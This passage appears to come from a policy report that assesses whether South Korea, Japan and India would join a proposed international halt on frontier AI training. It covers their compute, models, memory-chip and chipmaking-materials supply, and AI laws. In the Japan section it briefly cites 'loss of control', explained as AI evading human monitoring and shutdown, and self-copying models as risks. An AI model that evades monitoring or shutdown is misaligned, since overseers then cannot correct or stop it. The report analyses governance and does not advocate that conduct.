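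India would probably not join on MIRI's present terms unless Washington pressed it hard. It might well join an agreement that gave it a seat, replaced the two-power inspectors with an international body and guaranteed access to existing models. MK's proposal, with its outside inspectors, partly meets these conditions.

The ministry's reasoning also holds only while India has no frontier-sized project to give up. India can say that a pause does not concern it because its largest known training runs are around 10^24 FLOP and most of its GPUs are idle. That would change if Reliance filled its first halls at Jamnagar with H100s, or if Sarvam found the money for a much larger model. A coalition that wanted India's signature would find it easier to get before then.

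## South Korea: the memory-chip maker with frontier ambitions

South Korea's government wants to start building frontier models, whereas India's IT ministry sees nothing to pause because India does not build them. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His 2026 budget set aside about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, roughly three times the previous year's amount, and in October 2026 his science ministry announced a separate programme for frontier AI. South Korean companies also make most of the high-bandwidth memory in the world's AI chips, so the country could undermine a halt by supplying memory even if it never trained a dangerous model.

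### The contest for a national model

The ministry opened a competition for a national foundation model in June 2025. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, lent them GPUs and planned to drop some after each round. Naver, the country's largest search company, went out early. By August 2026 three teams remained: LG AI Research, part of the electronics group LG; the mobile operator SK Telecom; and the start-up Upstage.

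The August round also eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined late through an extra call for entrants and had the best benchmark score. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points. Ten experts awarded another 35, and a panel of 49 professional users and 185 members of the public awarded the last 25. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif's technology was world-class but its model had done slightly worse on usability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked the ministry for its detailed scores and the criteria behind them. If the ministry had wanted only the team most likely to reach the frontier, it would probably have kept Motif.

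By then the ministry had doubts about its own design. Anthropic had previewed a model called Claude Mythos in April, and Ryu said the government and the companies agreed that the competition had entered a completely different phase. The new frontier programme will begin in March 2027. The government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, and companies must match that amount. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of the state money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest is for training data.

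That comes to about $290,000 per GPU, roughly nine times the 2025 price of an H100. A Rubin chip is much faster than an H100, but the sum probably also covers networking, buildings, power and several years of operation.

South Korea's "frontier" target is lower than the word suggests. According to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026), Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and aimed instead to come close to China's best open models. China's models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so a programme that met this goal would still be behind the leaders. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, doubts the government has thought the aim through. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), he says that the original contest was also meant to produce a frontier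 model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

The contest will continue alongside the new programme. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, lend each 1,000 GPUs for the year, and let them decide whether to join the frontier effort or adapt their models for particular industries.

### How good the Korean models are

Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, according to Money Today (2026). Motif developed the model's architecture and much of the training software itself. If Motif trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the training run took about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. That is about as much as the training run for India's EKA-1 and slightly above the Strict Threshold in MIRI's draft. SK Telecom's A.X K2 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 have more than twice as many total parameters,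 with 692 billion and 750 billion.

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests, Motif 3 scored 47 in August 2026. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, A.X K2 scored 35 and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. Claude Opus 5 led with 63, so Motif 3 had reached about 75% of the leader's score, well short of the 95% target. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* (이) reports that all four contest teams beat the main European and Canadian models, and that the gap to the world's best model had narrowed from 19 points in January to 16. According to Edaily, Artificial Analysis called South Korea a "clear third place" behind the United States and China.

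South Korean models looked much worse by December. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, a Chinese report based on the South Korean outlet The Elec, lists scores from a new version of the index. Solar Pro 4 scored 14, A.X K2 scored 9 and LG's model scored 8, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. Amazon's first open-weight model had just entered at 38. Motif 3 was not on the new list.

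The score fell because the tests changed, not because the model got worse; Solar Pro 4 had scored 42 in August. Artificial Analysis' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, a page on an older Motif model, lists the nine tests in the new version, and several of them set long practical tasks such as automating office work or operating a computer through typed commands. Solar Pro 4 needed 50 minutes per task on average, compared with 6.8 minutes for similar models. Easier tests had hidden much of the difference between Korean and American models, as votes on Arena probably do for Chinese models.

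LG has tried to fix this weakness. In November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, a version of 2.0 with eight more weeks of training, and reported that its score on one office-automation test had risen from 16.9 to 74.6. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) points out that LG ran the tests itself, and that the DeepSeek model it narrowly beat on most of the four agent tests was a lightweight one. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was still ahead on three of them.

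MIRI's draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP in order to restrict this kind of work. In the second half of 2026, LG had access to about 1,000 state-funded Nvidia B200s, the generation after the H100. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% use those chips would reach the limit in 30 hours.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the method. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on the index in January 2026, so if the scale had not changed by August, Motif 3 was then still behind an American model at least seven months old. The compute method from the earlier sections implies a lag of nearly two and a half years, because one team's 1,000 B200s equal 2,300 H100s, about a 500th of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That overstates the gap, because the companies also have their own chips. A lag of one to two years is a reasonable estimate, and the December scores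 suggest it is closer to two.

South Korea is therefore the most likely candidate for the "next closest actor" that Scher and colleagues had in mind when they allowed a couple of years for a third country to catch up.

### The 260,000 GPUs

In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 GPUs. Samsung Electronics, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government are to get 50,000 each, and Naver's cloud business is to get 60,000. Most of the chips will belong to private companies, and only the government has said how many it has received.

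Ryu said on 9 November 2026 that 10,000 state-funded GPUs had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). A few days later the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the state had "secured" capacity equal to about 21,000 B200s and expected the rest by early 2027, according to Nam's *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (2026). Soha's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the same statement, says the state had received that capacity. The number running was probably between the two figures.

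Hyundai will take much longer. It plans to break ground on its AI data centre in March 2027, on reclaimed land about 200 km south-west of Seoul, and to start commercial operations in early 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group to establish two SPCs for AI data center project* (2026). Unless the company installs its GPUs somewhere else first, they would be undelivered or in storage if a halt came in the next three years.

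The table treats all the chips as B200s and uses the same 40% rate as before.

| Chips | Size in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (state support for one contest team) | 2,300 | 13 days | 17 years |
| 10,000 (state GPUs in use, November 2026) | 23,000 | 30 hours | 21 months |
| 21,000 (state capacity "secured") | 48,000 | 14 hours | 10 months |
| 50,000 (the share of Samsung, SK, Hyundai or the state) | 115,000 | 6 hours | 4 months |
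| 260,000 (the whole promise) | 600,000 | 70 minutes | 24 days |

With 50,000 of these GPUs in one well-connected cluster, a South Korean developer could repeat the largest training run of mid-2025 in four months. None of the five states has such a cluster today, as far as public figures show. The full 600,000 H100-equivalents would be only half of what Anthropic had a year earlier.

Much of the state's share already goes to companies, universities and research institutes. Some of it supports "AI for all", a free chatbot service for the whole population. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, a messaging company, were due to launch the service on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, notes that it will have no usage limits and that no other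 country has tried anything similar. At least half of the usage must run on the companies' own models, developed in South Korea, and another 30% on other Korean models. During a halt the government could use the chips for training, but only by cutting a service it had just promised to 51 million people. MIRI's draft would let that service continue.

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who promised the 260,000 GPUs, resigned on 12 November 2026. The ministry met Nvidia the next day and said that the plan was unchanged. Elon Musk claimed that many of Huang's supply deals had been handshakes, and a South Korean industry official told Nam that any verbal commitments might need checking. Nvidia had paid $1 billion for a 4.13% stake in Naver six days before Huang resigned, so it has a financial interest in South Korea that does not depend on him. Still, South Korea's frontier plans depend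 on Nvidia's decisions as well as on Washington's export rules.

### What the memory does

A processor in an AI chip can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers them faster. The manufacturer stacks eight or more thin memory chips, connects them with vertical wires through the silicon, and places the stack within millimetres of the processor. More than a thousand wires connect each stack to the processor.

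An H100 has five working memory stacks, which together hold 80 gigabytes and can send the processor about 3,350 gigabytes per second. The chip can therefore read its entire memory in about 24 thousandths of a second. With the ordinary memory of a good server, this would take roughly ten times as long, and the processor would be idle for most of that time. During training, the memory has to hold the model's parameters and the intermediate results used to correct them, so a larger model needs more memory, and therefore more chips, even if speed is unimportant.

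SK Hynix, part of the SK Group, made well over half of the world's HBM in 2025. Samsung and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest. The two South Korean companies together had about four-fifths of the market in mid-2025. Their individual shares change with each new generation of memory, so they may be quite different in late 2026.

China's case shows how important South Korean memory is. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's, despite state support and a large domestic chip industry. No other country under embargo could expect to do better unless it got memory from South Korea.

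A halt would require South Korea to stop those exports to holdouts and to share the companies' sales records. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, and nearly every chip suited to frontier training contains HBM. If inspectors knew how many stacks SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold, and to whom, they could estimate how many AI chips existed and compare that figure with what Nvidia and Huawei declared. A large difference would be a reason to look for a hidden cluster. South Korea could prevent this check by refusing to share the records.

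### Could South Korea make its own AI chips?

South Korea has a better chance than the other four. Samsung is one of very few companies that can manufacture processors at the most advanced scales, so the country already mass-produces both main parts of an AI chip, the processor and the memory. Two start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design and sell AI processors, and Upstage has worked with FuriosaAI to run Upstage's models on FuriosaAI's processors. These processors are mainly for running finished models, and no South Korean company has shown that it can train a frontier model on domestic hardware. Nvidia has agreed to let Korean AI chips connect to its platform, which may help their makers sell them but would add another dependency on the United States.

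The factories depend on foreign suppliers too. Samsung and SK Hynix buy lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, other equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and many of their chemicals from Japan. In 2019 Japan tightened its exports of three such materials during a political dispute, and South Korean chip makers had to find other suppliers quickly. If these countries joined a halt that Seoul refused and cut off supplies, the factories would keep running until they ran short of parts or chemicals, probably within months. A government planning to defy the coalition could stockpile both beforehand and use the finished memory in its own chips.

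The most dangerous form of a South Korean holdout would be for the state to divert Samsung's and SK Hynix's output to a private superintelligence project, but this is quite unlikely. Both companies earn their money by selling to the world, and they would lose most of those customers. Beijing could also close the large factories they own in China.

### Allies, electricity and people

The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and promises to defend it against nuclear-armed North Korea. Washington used the alliance to make Seoul give up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, and could use it again to press Seoul to join a halt. The pressure would be much greater if the United States and China led the halt together, because South Korea also sells a large share of its chips to China and would have no rival power to turn to.

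Power supply would probably slow a big project but not stop it. At about 2 kW for each B200, including its share of servers and cooling, all 260,000 GPUs would need around half a gigawatt. That is half the output of one large nuclear reactor, and South Korea has more than twenty. But demand is concentrated around Seoul, much of the generation is on distant coasts, and new power lines have taken a long time to build. That gives companies a reason to build far from the capital, as Hyundai is doing.

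Researchers are hard to count, but Stanford's AI institute, which tracks LinkedIn profiles, found that slightly more AI workers left South Korea than arrived in 2024. American companies pay far better and have more computing power. However, the contest has given several South Korean teams experience training a large model, which Russia can't offer and India has only begun to offer. Motif reached the highest score outside the United States and China with what Ryu called a small research staff. A halt might reverse the outflow of researchers, since South Koreans working abroad would lose the work that drew them there and could return to laboratories with plenty of modern chips.

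### The Basic Act and the Seoul summit

South Korea has gone further than India or Russia in regulating advanced AI. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law mostly promotes the industry, but it also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and sets duties for AI in sensitive areas such as health care. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life cycle. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

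The law's threshold is a hundred times higher than the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training altogether. By the estimates above, no South Korean model has come near the law's threshold, but the frontier programme might produce the first to cross it. Nvidia advertises its Rubin chips as about 3.5 times as fast at training as the B200's generation, so 10,000 of them would equal about 80,000 H100s and could reach 10^26 FLOP in five weeks. The law would then require the developers to manage their model's risks, whereas under the draft they would have had to stop within the first nine hours.

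In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies, including Samsung and Naver, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The promise was voluntary and each company sets its own limits, but the signatories accepted, in an agreement that the South Korean government brokered, that stopping is sometimes the right decision. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, the three teams still in the national contest, did not sign. At the summit, 27 countries, including South Korea, also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, but China did not sign.

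Two years later the government's emphasis is different. Bae wrote in September 2026 that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider. Ryu spoke of closing the gap when he presented the frontier programme on 2 October, less than three weeks after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower progress at the frontier. In August, Ryu had said that countries were beginning to restrict exports of powerful models, and that this made domestic technology more urgent for national security and economic sovereignty, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. These remarks explain why the government wants its own models, but not whether it would accept an international ban on superintelligence.

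### What South Korea might ask for

A halt would weaken some of the government's reasons for building frontier AI. If American and Chinese companies stopped improving their models, the gap that worries Bae would stop growing. The government would still fear losing access, because the United States could refuse to sell existing American models. South Korea might therefore sign if members guaranteed one another access to existing systems, including those for cyber defence, which Bae gives as a main purpose of the programme.

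North Korea would be a harder problem. It has already left one treaty to build a bomb, and South Korean officials would want proof that it had no hidden AI project, perhaps one using rented or smuggled chips. American and Chinese inspectors might reassure Seoul more than they would Delhi, since the United States is South Korea's ally and China has more influence over Pyongyang than any other country.

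The largest cost would fall on the memory makers. Chips are South Korea's biggest export, and the AI boom has turned HBM into one of its most profitable products. MIRI's draft would allow sales to members for approved uses, but it would end the race that makes companies order millions of new AI chips every year. A South Korean government could agree that superintelligence was dangerous and still hesitate to give up that income, with SK Hynix and Samsung lobbying against the agreement. The coalition would have to offer something for the lost sales before South Korea's memory reached the states it was trying to stop.

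## Japan: money, machine tools and modest models

South Korea's factories need Japanese chemicals and machines to make the memory in AI chips. That gives Japan at least as much influence over a halt as South Korea has, although Japan's AI models are weaker. The Japanese government mostly wants AI for robots, factories and offices. Masayoshi Son, the billionaire head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, openly wants superintelligence, but he is spending most of his money on it in the United States.

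### A plan for a shrinking workforce

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as an "innovation-first" law. The act created a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers and chaired by the prime minister, and it required a national plan. It lets the government investigate and advise AI companies but has no penalties.

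The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026), the revision came amid rapid change, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and called for much stronger defences against cyberattacks.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It emphasises "vertical AI", which specialises in one industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The main reason is that the working-age population is shrinking. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 put the fall outside Tokyo at about 15 million, or a fifth, over thirty years. The Japanese have also been slow to adopt AI. In a government survey for 2024, 27% of people had tried generative AI, compared with 69% in the United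 States and 81% in China.

A halt would not affect most of this programme, because a model that drives a forklift or drafts a loan application is narrow AI. It would directly affect the large general model that the cabinet is funding to achieve "AI Sovereignty" and avoid depending too much on any one country or company.

### Noetra and the trillion-yen model

On 30 June 2026 the economy ministry, METI, chose a SoftBank-led company called Noetra to build that model. State support could reach 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years (Chen 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). Of this, 387.3 billion yen is for fiscal 2026, and the rest depends on progress. The full amount would be nearly twice what South Korea has promised its frontier programme and more than five times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

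SoftBank, the electronics company NEC, Honda and Sony planned to take stakes of about 10% each, with smaller stakes for Nippon Steel and the three largest banks, according to Asia Today's *日 ‘AI 국가연합’ 출범…소프트뱅크·NEC·혼다·소니, 1조 파라미터 美中추격*. SoftBank and NEC would develop the model, and Honda and Sony would adapt it for cars, robots, games and chips. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that makes AI models and processors, was expected to join the work. Other Japanese companies will be able to adapt the model for their own use.

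The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* reports that Noetra's goal is a model with about one trillion parameters by the end of the decade, mainly for controlling machines. This is a modest target for 2030. The Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model of that size in July 2025, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 already has 750 billion parameters. India's Sarvam also plans a one-trillion-parameter model, and by the same estimate Noetra's training run would exceed MIRI's Strict Threshold but use less than a fifth of the compute that went into Grok 4.

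Noetra could afford much more. At the price South Korea has budgeted for Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, 1 trillion yen would buy about 21,000 of them. They would match roughly 170,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in three months.

A shortage of skilled developers may be the tighter limit. Asia Today reports that Noetra has about 100 developers, fewer than the hundreds whom Scher and colleagues consider critical at the top companies. Very few of Noetra's developers can have managed a training run of that size, because no Japanese organisation is known to have attempted one.

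### Japanese models, and models made Japanese

Several Japanese teams have trained large models from scratch. In 2024, Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. This took about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, as much as India's EKA-1 had taken two years earlier. A group led by the National Institute of Informatics, a public research centre, released a 172-billion-parameter model in December 2024, trained on 2.1 trillion tokens with about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built a model with 460 billion parameters. So at least two Japanese groups, one of them academic, had crossed MIRI's threshold by the end of 2024.

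These models were well behind the frontier. In its developers' own tests, PLaMo-100B did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 on Japanese tasks, more than a year after GPT-4 came out. The institute's model beat the older GPT-3.5 in Japanese. Artificial Analysis ranks South Korea third, which puts Japan fourth at best.

Other well-known Japanese models started from foreign ones. The Swallow models from the Institute of Science Tokyo build on Meta's Llama. ELYZA, part of the telecoms group KDDI, has used Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, ABEJA has used Qwen, and the online retailer Rakuten built its 2024 model on one from France's Mistral. The developers trained these models further on Japanese text, which costs a small fraction of what building a new model would. In a halt, these developers would be left with old models, as Russian developers would.

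Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, is harder to classify. One of its founders, Llion Jones, co-wrote the transformer paper with Ashish Vaswani. Sakana's best-known method mixes the parameters of existing open-weight models in many combinations, tests the results, keeps the best and repeats. In 2025 Sakana combined three companies' models in one search procedure, which solved over 30% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 23% for repeated attempts by the best single model.

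Methods like these would be hard to control under a halt, because mixing parameters uses almost no training compute and would stay under the 10^23 limit on further training. A coalition would have to rely on the draft's restrictions on research, which are harder to enforce than limits on chips. But the gains so far have been moderate, and the method depends on strong models made by others.

Sakana's approach may help explain why unnamed officials told Axios that Japan had closed in. A system that coordinates other companies' models could look strong in cyberattacks, the officials' main worry, without using a Japanese frontier model. No public score for a model trained in Japan supports the officials' claim.

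### Fugaku, ABCI and SoftBank's clusters

The table compares Japan's main state machines with SoftBank's, on the same assumptions as before.

| System | Who controls it | Size in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | RIKEN, a state research institute | 2,150 | 13 days | 18 years |
| ABCI 3.0 (2025) | AIST, a state research institute | 6,100 | 5 days | 6.5 years |
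| SoftBank's GPUs (mid-2025) | SoftBank | 13,700 | 2 days | 2.9 years |
| Sakai data centre, if 150 MW is full of H100s | SoftBank | 107,000 | 6.5 hours | 4.5 months |
| Fugaku's successor (about 2030) | RIKEN | 150,000 | 5 hours | 3 months |

Fugaku became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, but it uses general-purpose processors and would probably not reach 40% of its peak speed in AI training. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which AIST shares among many researchers and companies.

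RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia are developing Fugaku's successor, with a target of 600 exaflops for AI. The target is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chips can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Without skipping, it is 300 exaflops, and at the 16-bit precision used for the other machines it is 150, equal to about 150,000 H100s. The state would own a machine that could match the largest training run of mid-2025, about five years after that run. The US government could stop the project because Nvidia is to supply the GPUs.

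SoftBank had more than 10,000 GPUs of three generations by July 2025. That is about one ninetieth of the compute Anthropic had at the end of that year, 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and implies a lag of about 21 months by the rule from the earlier sections. The lag is probably longer because SoftBank rents out some of its GPUs.

SoftBank is converting a former Sharp television-panel factory in Sakai, near Osaka, into a much larger data centre that Noetra is to use. Tu (2026), in *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone*, names Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that controls Sharp, as a likely partner. SoftBank planned about 150 MW of capacity when it bought the site in 2025. If it fills that capacity with AI chips before a halt, Japan will have a cluster that would have been frontier-sized in 2025. Noetra's first state payment, about $2.4 billion,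 would cover most of the chips at H100 prices.

### What chip factories buy from Japan

Japanese companies make roughly 30% of the world's chipmaking equipment and about half of its chipmaking materials. Their shares are much higher at certain steps, as these approximate figures show.

| Step in making an AI chip | Main Japanese suppliers | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Growing and slicing the silicon wafer | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | About half |
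| Making the light-sensitive coating (photoresist) | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | About 90% |
| Applying and developing the coating | Tokyo Electron | About 90% |
| Checking the masks for the most advanced lithography | Lasertec | Nearly all |
| Thinning and cutting finished wafers | Disco | More than two-thirds |
| Insulating film for the chip's package | Ajinomoto | Nearly all |
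| Testing the chip | Advantest | More than half |

To print a pattern on a wafer, a factory first coats the wafer with photoresist. ASML's machine then shines light through a mask, which changes the exposed parts of the coating so that a chemical can wash part of it away. The factory etches the bare areas and repeats the cycle dozens of times. ASML's machines can't pattern wafers without photoresist, and it keeps for only some months, so no country can stockpile enough to last for years.

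Japan used this power against South Korea in 2019, and in July 2023 it began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in line with American controls on China. On 15 November 2026 the State Department released a declaration by Japan, the United States, Britain and seven other countries on protecting AI supply chains. They drew it up "with China in mind", according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

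Japan could do more to block a holdout than to supply one. If it stopped selling to a holdout, that country could hardly make advanced chips. If Japan stayed outside the halt and kept selling, it could not equip another holdout by itself, because the buyer would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea or the United States.

Punishing Japan would also be expensive, because an embargo on its goods would stop chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States within months. A coalition might accept that, since it wants fewer AI chips anyway, but the same factories make processors for phones, cars and hospitals.

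### Could Rapidus make chips that nobody monitors?

Japan makes chipmaking tools but lost its place in advanced processors decades ago. Rapidus, founded in 2022 by eight companies including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, is trying to regain it with a factory at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. It licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM, started a pilot line in April 2025 and showed its first working transistors that July. It plans mass production in 2027, and by 2025 the state had promised it about 1.7 trillion yen. Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip and is trying to skip several generations at once. TSMC started mass production at 2 nanometres in late 2025, after decades of making chips.

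If Rapidus succeeded, processors would no longer be the scarce part. A standard wafer fits about 60 processors the size of an H100. If half worked, 100,000 processors would need about 3,300 wafers, less than a week's output at the 25,000 wafers a month Rapidus hopes to reach. Japan could also design the processors. Preferred Networks has made its own AI processors for years, and in January 2025 it agreed with Rapidus and the cloud company Sakura Internet to work towards domestic AI infrastructure.

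Memory would be the bottleneck. At five stacks per processor, 100,000 processors need 500,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which no Japanese company mass-produces. The American company Micron makes memory chips in Hiroshima but does much of its stacking in Taiwan. A government that defied a halt could seize the Hiroshima factory, but it would then have to build a stacking line and get it to work without Micron's help, a task China still struggles with.

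Rapidus also depends on ASML's lithography machines, American design software and equipment, and IBM's process. Those suppliers could stop servicing the factory as soon as a dispute began. It would probably keep running for some months, and if it had already solved its production problems, it could make a dangerous number of processors in that time, though this is unlikely before 2030.

If Japan joined a halt, inspectors could easily monitor Rapidus by counting the wafers going in and the chips coming out, because all its advanced wafers would come from one site. The main danger would be the Japanese government refusing inspection, and it would have to refuse its main ally as well as its suppliers.

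### Where SoftBank's money goes

Son told SoftBank's shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he described as 10,000 times smarter than a human and expected within about ten years. No business leader in Russia or India has both his wealth and that aim. In June 2026, aged 68, he said he planned to stay in charge for another 10 to 15 years and focus on AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics, according to Japan Herald's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion*.

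Son relies on OpenAI for models. By early 2026 SoftBank had invested or promised about $65 billion in the company, ten times the maximum that the Japanese state will give Noetra over five years. Son also chairs Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and the American software company Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. SoftBank has sold its Nvidia shares and borrowed heavily to pay for this. In Japan it sells OpenAI's products to companies through a joint venture, alongside its own smaller models.

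Japan does have an ambition to build superintelligence, but nearly all of the work falls under US jurisdiction. A halt that bound OpenAI would stop Son's project without Tokyo doing anything. It would also hurt SoftBank badly, since OpenAI's value depends on better models, so Son would have good reason to lobby the Japanese government against signing. But he would struggle to fund a rival project in Japan, because the halt would have wiped out much of the wealth he needed.

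### "Loss of control" and the text Japan did not sign

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told a meeting on AI security that France hosted on 9 November 2026 that frontier AI brings new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, which is the danger behind MIRI's draft. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) explains loss of control as AI evading human monitoring and shutdown until people can hardly regain control. Putin's speech two weeks later was mostly about people misusing AI.

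Yet Japan did not join the document that came out of the meeting, which required little. Its supporters back independent evaluations and better incident reporting, and developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the document. ASCII reports that the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government was still considering its response and should not commit itself in advance to a particular approach. The text remains open and Japan may still join, but a government that hesitates over it would hesitate much longer over a treaty that bans training runs.

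Takaichi prefers the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 as chair of the G7, a group that does not include China. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks developers to test their systems for risks such as help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and self-copying models, and says they should not build systems that pose unacceptable risks. But it is voluntary, sets no limit on compute, and lets each company judge what is unacceptable. Japan also wants to host an AI summit soon, though Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have already claimed 2027 and 2028.

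The government does not appear to have directly answered Amodei's September call to slow frontier AI development. Its clearest move since then is a plan, outlined by a government panel on 27 November, to add penalties to the 2025 law. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), providers of highly capable services would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and to report serious harm. If a provider fell short, the government would first recommend a correction and then order one. Only companies that ignored an order or a request for a report would be punished. The newspaper Nikkei put the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $627,000.

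The plan would be a poor basis for enforcing a halt because it applies to services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Even if it used training compute to decide which services it covers, as MIRI's draft does for training runs, it would not reach a laboratory that trained a dangerous model but offered it to nobody. The outline also rules out punishing research directly and leaves open whether officials may inspect company premises. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) suggests that the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, so the obligations would fall largely on foreign firms. In the same week, the government began to discuss which other rules to relax so that AI spreads faster, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

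The government's plan to roughly double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, using the British institute as a model, would be more useful. The institute might carry out the technical investigations under the new law, and its staff could one day check Japanese training runs for an international body.

Japan would probably join a halt that the United States led. It depends on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence. It has the materials and skill to make its own bomb, but it joined the NPT and accepts international inspectors. It would also lose less than South Korea, because Japanese toolmakers serve every kind of chip factory and Noetra's model does not yet exist.

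Japan would object most to China's role. Relations have been poor since November 2025, when Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japan using force, so Chinese inspectors would be about as unwelcome in Japan as in India. Japan would probably ask for the same changes as India: an international inspectorate, a seat on the council and assured access to existing models. In May 2026, when Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos to a few organisations, Japan's three largest banks were still trying to get access, according to Jiji Press's *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026), while Takaichi rushed to defend the country against attackers who might use the model.

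## Israel: concentrated talent, little computing power

Israel has about a twelfth of Japan's population and no model project on the scale of Noetra. But it has more AI specialists for its size than any other country that Stanford's AI institute measures, and foreign companies employ thousands of Israelis to design chips. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up whose only stated aim is to build superintelligence, has an office in Tel Aviv. In 2026 Israel had too little computing power to do much with this talent on its own, but chips already on order could change that from 2027.

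### A small country with many specialists

In 2024 about 2% of Israel's LinkedIn members had AI skills or jobs, the highest share in the world by Stanford's count. The total number is still small, because Israel's whole technology industry employs roughly 400,000 people. Most of the country's AI specialists build products on other companies' models.

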